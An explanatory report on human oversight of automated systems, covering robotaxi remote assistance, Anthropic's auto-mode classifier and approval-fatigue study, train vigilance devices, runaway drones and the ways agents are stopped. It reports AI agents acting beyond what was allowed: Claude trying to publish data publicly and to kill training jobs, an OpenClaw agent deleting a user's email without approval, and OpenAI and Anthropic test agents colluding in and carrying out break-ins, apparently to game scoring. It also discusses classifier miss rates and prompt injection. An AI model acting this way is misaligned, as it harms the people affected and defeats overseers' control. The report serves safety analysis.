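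When one wrong answer could do much more harm than the other, a company could ask two assistants and move the car only if they agree. If each wrongly answered "No" in one of 50 such cases, independently, both would be wrong in one of 2,500. The real improvement would be smaller because both would be looking at the same pictures. But the car would wait only a few seconds longer behind a school bus.

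Tesla gives its remote staff more power than Waymo does. The two companies' letters, from February and March 2026, describe these arrangements:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Usual job | Advise a car that asks | Advise a car that asks, change its path, or nudge it a short distance |
| Remote driving | None | A last resort when everything else has failed |
| Speed | A tool can prompt a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph | Staff can take over at 2 mph or less and then drive at up to 10 mph |
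| Typical one-way delay | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad | Not disclosed |

Waymo's shoulder tool is fairly close to remote driving, since a person prompts the car to move forward at a fixed steering angle. In February, Waymo said nobody had ever used it outside training.

Delay matters much more for a remote driver than for an adviser. A pedestrian who steps out has to appear on the remote driver's screen, the driver has to react, and the command has to travel back. In that time, a car moving at speed $v$ covers

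$$d = v\,(t_{\text{picture}} + t_{\text{reaction}} + t_{\text{command}}).$$

If the signal takes a quarter of a second each way and the operator takes one second to react, a car at 10 miles per hour travels 6.7 metres before it starts to brake, and a car at 2 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres. The signal delay is an assumption, since Tesla doesn't publish its own, but the calculation explains why both companies restrict speed so tightly.

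An adviser can take several seconds to answer a question such as how to get round a parked lorry, because the car is still driving itself. If the scene changes before the answer arrives, the car has to detect that the advice is out of date. Some jobs are even less urgent, such as those an assistant in Novi did after a Waymo car hit a student on foot. According to the NTSB, the assistant phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

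Tesla argues that remote control lets it quickly move a car out of a bad position, without waiting for a firefighter or an employee to reach it. That would have been useful in San Francisco, where tow-truck operators spent hours removing robotaxis. It is hard to tell which approach is safer overall. Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote staff played a part, and neither company listed any in its letter. Waymo claimed confidentiality, and Tesla did not address the question individually.

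### One dangerous command each

An approval prompt is supposed to help a person catch the rare bad command among many harmless ones. In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people do this. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an artificial test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

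Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command they were asked to approve. Auto mode, the automated reviewer that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused six that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

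| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and auto mode for every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. People refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. They were therefore poor at catching its mistakes, at least while they were also answering all the routine prompts.

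With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The set-up is a bigger worry, because Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to support a change that lets customers get more work out of that product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a developer would surely look harder at a command to delete her own database. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

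Fatigue may not fully explain the decline over a session, since people who had already answered 50 prompts could have been clicking quickly from the start. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair test would also count the harmless commands the filter would have blocked, but Anthropic gives no such figure for this experiment.

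Even taking the 89% at face value, an agent that runs for a long time gives the filter many chances to fail. If ten dangerous commands each have an independent 11% chance of getting past it, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.89^{10} \approx 69\%.$$

A person who catches 13.6% would almost certainly let at least one through. The commands may not be independent, though. If an agent keeps trying the same thing, the filter may block every attempt or miss every attempt. Auto mode also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, so a persistent agent might not get as far as ten commands.

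Poor reviewers are more likely to catch a fault that repeats. Suppose the shop owner had to approve every message and caught each wrong date 13.6% of the time. On average, about six wrong messages would go out before she refused one, compared with 240 if she only checked the log every eight hours. Even if she caught only 5% of them, the average would be 19. This assumes that she has a fresh chance to notice the error in each message, and she would have to answer a prompt every minute all day. But she would have only one chance to catch a command that deletes a database.

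### Letting software review the agent

In auto mode, a program called a classifier checks each of Claude's actions for anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Safe actions go ahead. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

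In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes on about two thousand computing units and delete training jobs in progress. Auto mode blocked both actions. Anthropic selected these successes itself, so they illustrate what auto mode can catch but not how often it fails.

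Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These sessions are closer to normal work than the experiment is, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another AI model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

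Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the classifier had only learned to catch the ones Anthropic had seen.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models running auto mode, and none succeeded. With permission checks off and no additional safeguards, Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The test is good evidence that the models resisted these attacks, but auto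 mode had very little room to reduce the success rate further.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people get tired of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than asking them constantly. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He describes an attack in which an agent follows a software package's instructions to download some model files before running its tests. The download command looks normal, but the program it fetches steals data. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

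Restricting access seems safer than filtering where it is practical, because a filter can miss a well-disguised theft, while an agent with no access to the customer list can't leak it. But MJ Rathbun needed its access to do its work, and the shop's agent needs to know who the customers are to tell them when their parcels will arrive.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Users adapted to approval prompts as they gained experience, according to Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, before the company changed the default. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting Claude in 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

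Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, noting that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

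The figures fit both descriptions. Interruptions nearly doubled, but users still did not interrupt about 91% of turns. Experienced users may also give Claude longer tasks. Each turn then leaves more time for an interruption, so the rate per hour may have risen less or not at all. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled from the start.

In 32% of interruptions, people wanted to supply missing technical context or correct something, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this supervision is about getting better work, not preventing damage. An interruption can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it can't restore files the agent has already deleted.

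More complex tasks appear to get less human involvement. On Anthropic's service for software developers, people were involved in some form in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It also estimates that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. These figures rely on Claude's own classifications and cover only one company's models, but if they are roughly right, a person could review every irreversible action by checking fewer than one action in a hundred.

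### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem is more fundamental than too many prompts, because "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's plans, tools and actions, usually in less time than she needs to read about them. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. She also loses practice at the work, as Bainbridge warned, and becomes less able to recognize a mistake.

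They also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose tired reviewers approve 80% of plans that describe their risks frankly and 95% of plans that sound smooth and confident. If a developer trains the agent on these approvals, training will favour smooth, confident plans, and the next reviewer will have even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training treats approval as evidence that the work was good.

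The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the part of the argument about fatigue. The experiment compares different points within a session, so it provides little evidence about whether people lose their skills over months. For evidence of skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other forms of automation, developers' accounts of their own experience, and early results such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. They present the feedback loop as a risk but don't demonstrate it in an agent.

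One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions they have to authorize. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but warn that a tired person may not read them and that an explanation can make a wrong action more convincing.

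Anthropic holds that a person can oversee an agent well without approving each action, provided that she can intervene when something important happens. Mitchell and colleagues also don't want people clicking through endless prompts, and their own proposals include automated checks before human review. The two sides disagree more about the effect on a user who stops looking at routine actions. She may be fresher when an important one comes up, but she may also know too little about what the agent is doing to recognize it as important.

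Neither the experiment nor the usage data settles this. A useful test would let people work with auto mode for several months, then give them one serious decision and compare how they handle it with how people who had approved every step do. Until then, Anthropic has decent evidence that auto mode works better than approving actions out of habit, but much less evidence that its users remain ready to intervene.

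### Asking fewer and better questions

One way to make a person's answers more useful is to let software handle routine requests first. As an invented example, suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, one of them dangerous. If a filter catches 89% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, it will block about 11 commands on average, and roughly one block in 12 will be justified. A person who reviews only the blocked commands has far fewer decisions to make, and each command she sees is much more likely to be dangerous. She can't catch the dangerous commands that the filter allows, because she never sees them. Her workload also depends heavily on the rate of wrongful blocks. If it were 10%, she would have about 100 prompts to review and might go back to approving them without reading them.

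*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article about satisfied users, describes some Anthropic customers who already combine the two. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. People reviewed actions badly in the experiment, but they may do better here because they have fewer to check and the consequences are more obvious.

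Mitchell and colleagues suggest several changes to the review itself:

- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together.
- The reviewer records her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The employer plants known errors in the agent's output, and a reviewer who misses them takes a break or gets retraining.
- Someone who benefits from approving the work doesn't review it.

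Presenting changes together helps the reviewer see how they fit, but it only works for changes the reviewer can still undo. Recording a decision before seeing a recommendation suits slower decisions, such as whether an agent should replace a database. It would have been awkward for the assistant in Austin, who was given only a picture and a question, with no recommendation to resist. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results of planted-error tests for workplace surveillance, and that reviewers could learn to perform well only on the test.

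Pay and targets can undermine this. Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and handling time. Quick answers prevent queues, but an assistant who is unsure about a school bus needs to know that taking another ten seconds won't count against her.

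## What a machine does when nobody responds

When a remote operator doesn't respond, she may be asleep, busy with another machine or cut off by a failed data link. The machine usually can't detect the reason, so its designer has to decide beforehand what it will do without a response.

### Continue, stop, return or hand over

There are four basic choices, and any of them can be wrong.

| Action | When it works | How it goes wrong |
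|---|---|---|
| Continue | The last instruction still fits, or stopping is dangerous | A fault keeps running |
| Stop | Standing still is safe | The machine blocks a road or leaves a job half done |
| Return | The machine can still find and follow a clear route | The way back is another unsupervised journey |
| Hand over | Someone else is available and knows enough to act | The second person has to catch up, or doesn't respond either |

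The best choice can change during a single journey. Stopping a train is harmless at a platform but traps the passengers if the train is in a tunnel with a fire on board.

Designers also have to choose how a system treats silence. An AI agent normally waits when an approval prompt goes unanswered, so silence counts as a refusal. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's bombing simulation fired unless the operator vetoed it, so silence counted as consent, whether the operator had studied the target and agreed or had left the room.

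### How a timeout works

A timeout is a rule that triggers an action when an expected signal doesn't arrive in time. If the shop owner gave her agent one, it might work like this:

1. The agent messages her every hour and expects a reply.
2. It waits 10 minutes.
3. If she hasn't replied, it phones her, in case she missed the message, and waits another 5 minutes.
4. It then contacts her business partner and waits 15 minutes.
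5. If he doesn't answer either, it stops writing to customers and saves the unsent messages.

The last step is the fallback, which should work without anyone's help. If the owner loses interest just after replying to a message, the agent runs for another 90 minutes before it stops: an hour until the next message, then half an hour waiting for a reply.

Shorter waits would reduce that time but would also produce more false stops, in which the agent halts although the owner is at her desk and just slow to reply. Suppose her replies take 5 minutes on average when she is at work, and the chance that one takes longer than $L$ minutes is $e^{-L/5}$. If the agent stopped after 10 minutes, it would stop wrongly at 13.5% of checks, or about once in a day with eight checks. Waiting 20 minutes longer seems worthwhile, because the agent would then stop wrongly only about once in 50 days.

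A simple model gives the best limit. Let $m$ be her average reply time, $f$ the cost of a false stop, $q$ the share of checks at which she has really gone, and $d$ the average damage per minute that the agent does without her. If $q$ is small, the cost per check is roughly $f e^{-L/m} + qdL$, which is lowest at

$$L = m \ln\left(\frac{f}{qdm}\right).$$

Suppose a false stop is as bad as 30 wrong messages, the operator has left at one check in 100, and an abandoned agent sends one wrong message every 10 minutes on average. The agent should then wait about 43 minutes for a reply before stopping. If it did a hundred times as much damage, the best wait would still be about 20 minutes, because shorter waits cause so many false stops. Halving the operator's reply time would shorten the best wait by nearly as much, so a louder alert may help more than a carefully chosen limit.

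Real replies are less regular than the model assumes, because people go to lunch and phones run out of battery. The model also leaves out that people often disable a safeguard that keeps annoying them.

### The pedal at Waterfall

A dead man's control stops a machine unless a person keeps showing that they are present. On a train, it is usually a pedal or handle that the driver has to hold. If the driver lets go, the brakes come on almost immediately.

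On 31 January 2003, a train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve near Waterfall, in New South Wales, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found a high probability that the driver had become incapacitated shortly after leaving Waterfall station. A separate Special Commission determined that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to an archive summary at Research Data Australia. The train kept accelerating under full power and entered the curve at about 117 km/h. The speed limit there was 60 km/h, and the train would overturn at about 110 km/h.

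The driver could operate the dead man's control with either a twist handle or a foot pedal. The pedal triggered the emergency brakes if he pressed it too hard or too lightly. He weighed about 118 kg, and the weight of his legs probably held the pedal in the right position after he collapsed. Police volunteers of the same height and weight reproduced this in a simulator. Investigators also measured the pedals on this train and five others. A driver needed 84 to 96 newtons of force to set them, but they released only when the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons.

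The train's pedal passed its functional tests after the accident. In routine inspections, an engineer had pressed it with a foot until an indicator light came on. This showed that the pedal could detect a foot, but a foot was also pressing it on the day of the crash.

The State Rail Authority had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988, one of its instructors reported that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal down. The manufacturer first replied that it couldn't reproduce this, then wrote in March 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Several risk assessments followed, but nobody fixed the pedal.

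Some drivers appear to have defeated the pedal by wedging a signal flag between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 train cars they sampled at random. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, and nothing suggests that the driver who died had ever used a flag this way. Other drivers had complained of injuries like repetitive strain from the controls, so a wedge may have spared them pain as well as effort.

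The handle did not provide a second defence, because the train kept running if either the handle or the pedal registered a driver. Adding a sensor this way creates another way for the check to pass when the driver is absent. Requiring both signals would make the check stricter but would also cause more false stops.

The railway also counted on the guard at the other end of the train, who could apply the emergency brakes, but he was a weak fallback because nobody had prepared him to take over. He knew the driver as a careful man, and at least 37% of trains that January had exceeded the speed limit on the approach to the curve. He noticed something was wrong only when the train didn't brake at the usual place, which was too late. He had no training in recognising a runaway train, and drivers generally expected a guard to call them before touching the brakes.

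### Vigilance devices on trains

A vigilance device requires the driver to do something at intervals. If the driver doesn't, it typically shows a light, sounds an alarm, and then applies the brakes.

The German version, SIFA, addresses the problem with the Waterfall pedal. Peter and colleagues describe a control that the driver holds down but must briefly release at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a lamp lights at 30 seconds, a horn sounds at 32.5, and the train stops automatically at 35. Releasing the control for more than 5 seconds also triggers the emergency brakes. An unconscious driver's legs can hold a pedal down, but the driver is unlikely to release it and press it again.

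American locomotives that travel faster than 25 mph have a similar device called an alerter. According to the federal rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, the time before the alarm, in seconds, depends on the speed $v$ in miles per hour:

$$t = \frac{2400}{v}.$$

The interval before the alarm sounds is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 30 seconds at 80 mph. The train travels two thirds of a mile in that time at either speed, so the rule in effect limits distance. It allows an error of 10 seconds either way, which is a sixth of a mile at 60 mph. Below 20 mph, the interval is about two minutes.

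Moving the throttle, sounding the horn and some other actions reset the timer, so a busy driver should seldom hear the alarm. According to the definition in OMB.report's *49 CFR 229*, the brakes stop the train if the driver neither moves a control nor acknowledges the alarm. For some passenger trains, CustomsMobile's *49 CFR 238.751* lets a driver who has missed the alarm cancel the automatic braking by acknowledging the alarm and operating the brake controls as the railway specifies. This reduces the disruption from a false alarm, and the train still stops if the driver is unconscious.

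At Waterfall, about 70 seconds passed between the driver's last action and the train overturning. The NSW Ministry of Transport's investigators concluded that a vigilance device like the one on some other trains in the state would have braked in time. The device had to take account of speed and the driver's actions, because only devices that did so could finish their warnings in under a minute. A train might overturn sooner on another stretch of track, so the investigators didn't consider any vigilance device a complete substitute for a dead man's control.

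The Special Commission recommended that all trains have at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated driver. The government supported this in principle, and all but one class of the operator's passenger trains already complied, according to the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator's *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018).

Drivers can acknowledge a vigilance device out of habit or fall asleep for a few seconds between acknowledgements. TAIC, New Zealand's transport accident investigator, recommended that the railway company Tranz Rail revise its device to protect better against these microsleeps, and the company accepted.

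Leach's *High tech data gathering to help tackle fatigue among train drivers* explains that a microsleep may also have caused the November 2016 tram crash in Croydon, south London, which killed seven people. The tram took a 20 km/h bend at 73 km/h. Rail Engineer's *Microsleep causes accidents* reports that investigators told the operator to look into two technologies, one to monitor drivers' alertness and one to brake automatically when a tram goes too fast. When the operator tried to monitor alertness, the drivers' union called strikes on two days.

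Cameras may eventually replace the button. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (July 2026) examined systems that continuously monitor a driver for signs of fatigue or distraction and give a warning. These systems could detect a microsleep, but they would have the same problem with false alarms as the gaze monitors in cars.

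Automatic speed control seems the better safeguard for a train on a bend, because it works without any information about the driver, but it can take years to introduce. The Special Commission recommended automatic train protection in January 2005, and in 2018 the work in New South Wales was still unfinished, with a target date of May 2021.

### Drones that lose their link

A lost link is a break in the data connection between a system and its remote operator. Few drones can simply stop, so they store a procedure to follow. Typically, the aircraft waits briefly in case the connection returns, then flies to a holding point and circles while the operators try to reconnect. If they can't, it flies home and lands, or comes down somewhere it is unlikely to hurt anyone. It can also broadcast a code to alert air traffic controllers to the lost link.

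The operator has to keep the stored route up to date, since a route that was clear at take-off may later lead through a storm. The aircraft also has to be able to fly the route, which the drone at Nogales couldn't do because its engine had stopped.

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing over a tonne, took off from Patuxent River in Maryland on a test flight. About 75 minutes later, its operators lost contact with it, according to FlightGlobal. A program should then have brought it straight back to land, but a Navy spokesman said in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* that this "did not happen as planned". The helicopter flew 23 miles north-north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington and came within 40 miles of the city, according to Federal News Network's *U.S. Navy drove violates airspace*.

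The operators had no control of the helicopter for about half an hour. The military nearly sent fighters after it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course*. The operators restored the link from a different ground control station and landed the helicopter safely. An admiral blamed a "software logic flaw", as The Register's *'Software error' sends droid off military reservation* (2010) reports, and the Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts.

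On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of an armed Reaper drone on a combat mission in Afghanistan. They could no longer connect to it or send it commands, according to Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*. *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) reports that the drone was heading for Tajikistan and that repeated attempts to regain control failed. The Air Force then fired a missile at it.

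The Air Force sent a crewed F-15E fighter, which shot the drone down over a remote area before it could cross the border. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* records that the wreck hit a mountainside and that there were no reports of civilian injuries. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* describes it as the first time a human pilot had to shoot down a runaway drone.

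The Air Force would not speculate about the cause that week, so it is unclear whether the Reaper's lost-link procedure failed or never started. The other aircraft was the last fallback available, and few operators have one. Earlier that year, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile also lost contact, failed to return to its base and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009).

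These cases are poor evidence of how often lost-link procedures fail, because a drone that flies home as programmed doesn't make the news. They are also more than 15 years old. But they do cast doubt on the assumption that a lost link and a failed automatic return are independent, since a software or power fault could cause both. Suppose an aircraft loses its link on one flight in 100 and the automatic return fails one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, one flight in 10,000 would end in a runaway. At worst, every lost link would come with a failed return, and the rate would be one flight in 100.

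The other ground station helped the Fire Scout's operators because it gave them a second way to send commands. Any backup for a lost link needs to be at least partly independent of whatever broke the link.

### Cars that pull over

When an automated car cannot safely continue, it falls back to a minimal risk condition, which is usually a stop. This reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Stopping in its lane is quick but may block traffic, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. Pulling over clears the lane but requires more driving after something has already gone wrong.

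On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but ran her over and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over to the kerb, its fallback after some kinds of collision, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

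Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then moved to clear the lane, more or less as designed, which would have been reasonable after a minor side impact. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a crash.

A remote assistant could hardly have prevented this, because a car at 7 mph covers 20 feet in two seconds, which is barely enough time for a person to respond. A rule might have prevented it by requiring a car that hits something to stay where it is until a person has looked at the pictures. But the car may then stand in a live lane for half a minute or more, and on a fast road another vehicle could run into it. That risk seems worth taking on a city street, when a pedestrian could be under the car, but on a motorway pulling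 over might well be safer.

A fallback often has to use the same sensors and software that have just failed to interpret the situation, so it should require as little interpretation as possible. This generally favours stopping over more complex manoeuvres.

### Ships and their shore control centres

Stopping is often a bad fallback for a ship, because a ship without power drifts, and in a narrow channel it may drift onto rocks or into other traffic. An unmanned ship may need several fallbacks, such as slowing down, holding position with its thrusters, anchoring, or continuing to open water, which may be safest even when the link to shore has failed.

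Crewed ships already have a good system for an officer who stops responding. On ships with a bridge watch alarm, the officer must reset it at a set interval of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't, a light comes on, and 15 seconds later an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds it sounds where the captain or a backup officer is, and usually 90 seconds after that it alerts more of the crew. The alarm calls people who can take charge and never stops the ship. This works because several qualified people live aboard.

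MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned cargo ships that ended in 2015, proposed a shore control centre where each operator would monitor six ships. The operator would see a summary of each ship's condition and get a warning when something moved outside its normal range. A separate team, led by a captain, would handle any ship in serious difficulty from a room equipped like a ship's bridge.

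This arrangement gives the first operator a manageable job and leaves the hardest decisions to people who aren't watching six screens. But the captain takes over without having followed the situation, and can't feel the ship roll or hear its engines. Full displays and simulator practice help, as does handing over early, while the ship is still far from land. The same reset alarm could also work ashore if it called a colleague when the operator didn't respond.

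### Stopping an AI agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's AI laboratory, set an OpenClaw agent to work on her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting messages without her approval. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post reproduced by PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing* (2026). She had to run to the Mac mini that was hosting it.

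Yue had come to trust the agent after it worked well for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her report that, during context compaction, the agent lost her instruction to ask first. A model can only work with a limited amount of text at a time, so the program running it periodically replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The summary apparently left out her instruction.

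According to the database, the agent tried to delete emails. Yue, whose account is more direct evidence, posted that it did delete them. In one of her screenshots, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), she told the agent that it stopped only once she had killed all the processes on the host. The agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but the promise offers very little assurance because the agent had just lost an instruction.

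A stop message typed to an agent is a request, because the model has to read it and comply. Killing the process works whatever the model does. Yue could send stop messages from her phone, but she could kill the process only at the Mac mini. A remote stop command should go to the program that runs the agent, or to something outside that program, and it should take effect without waiting for the agent to finish what it is doing. Yue might also have been able to use her phone to cut off the agent's access to her email account, if the connection was revocable. That would have protected the inbox even with the agent still running.

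Stopping an agent completely can take some care. It may have started other programs or scheduled jobs, as MJ Rathbun did, and these can continue after the main process ends. An abrupt stop could also leave a task half done, for example with half of the shop's order records in a new system and half still in the old one. A good fallback would start no new actions, finish or undo the current one if that is safe, save a record, and notify someone. But if the agent is deleting an inbox, an abrupt stop is clearly better.

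Time and budget limits end a run without anyone sending a command, but an agent can empty an inbox long before it reaches a daily limit. A limit on deletions per hour would have suited Yue's case better.

A heartbeat check looks for a regular signal that a program is still running. If the signal stops, a second program restarts the first or raises an alarm. This catches a crash but not an agent that is doing the wrong thing, because it still sends the signal. In OpenClaw, however, a heartbeat is a scheduled prompt that tells the agent to look for things to do, every half hour by default. It keeps the agent working while its operator is away.

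Many current products have simpler safeguards, such as spending caps, limits on running time or the number of steps, approval prompts that wait for an answer, and a stop button. Large computer systems routinely use heartbeat checks on programs. Safeguards that respond to the operator's absence seem much rarer. Few products, if any, pause an agent because its owner hasn't looked at it for a day, or contact a second named person before pausing it. Richard and colleagues' expiry conditions for military agents are recommendations, and a stop command that reliably reaches every program an agent has started is still more of an aim than a standard feature.

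A presence check for agents would also need to be better designed than the pedal at Waterfall. MJ Rathbun's operator would probably have passed a simple one, because the operator was answering the agent's reports with a few words at a time. A check that required some knowledge of the work would be harder to pass without looking. The shop's agent could show its owner one real order each morning and ask her to type the delivery date from the supplier's own website. The agent would pause if she didn't answer, and answering would give her a good chance of noticing that 5 June had become 6 May.

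## How long harm goes unnoticed

A presence check shows only that someone is around. The shop owner could pass this check by typing in the right delivery date every morning and still not know that her agent had been sending customers the wrong prices. Such a fault can continue until somebody recognises it, and a few recent cases are dated well enough to measure how long that took.

The table measures the time from the first harm until someone able to deal with it knew about it. Knight Capital was a US trading firm whose software sent millions of unwanted orders. In the other cases, AI agents being tested by OpenAI or Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

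| Case | Harm began | Who noticed, and when | Delay | Cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 1 August 2012, when the market opened | Its own staff, almost at once, but the orders continued for 45 minutes | 45 minutes to stop it | Over $460 million |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July | 2 to 5 days | Stolen credentials, some private data and code |
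| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, on 20 July | 9 days | The same, plus a break-in at OpenAI itself |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | Up to 55 days | Non-public statistics and file names read |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | The Australian agency, on 11 September | 85 days | No further harm known |
| Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | Anthropic, by 30 July | Up to 4 months | Break-ins at three organisations |

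### Knight Capital

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial regulator, traces the failure back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the feature.
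3. From 27 July 2012 it installed new software on the router's eight servers. This reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, orders with the switch on reached that server and started Power Peg, which had no working counter to stop it.

Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost about $10 million a minute while the fault ran.

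Knight had a chance to prevent the harm. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, one of its systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once people have learned to ignore a certain kind of email, 97 of them are hardly more likely to be read than one. If one person had instead had a 5% chance of reading each email, independently of the others, the chance that she would read at least one would have been over 99%. A reader would also have needed to know what Power Peg was, nine years after the firm stopped using it.

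When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, and the unwanted positions, growing at their average rate, would have passed it in about a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen raised no alarm, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

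Knight's staff noticed the problem early and spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong, while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If a junior employee had been allowed to disconnect it before anyone knew the cause, the firm would probably have saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

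### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attacking agents seemed to be looking for clues about how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

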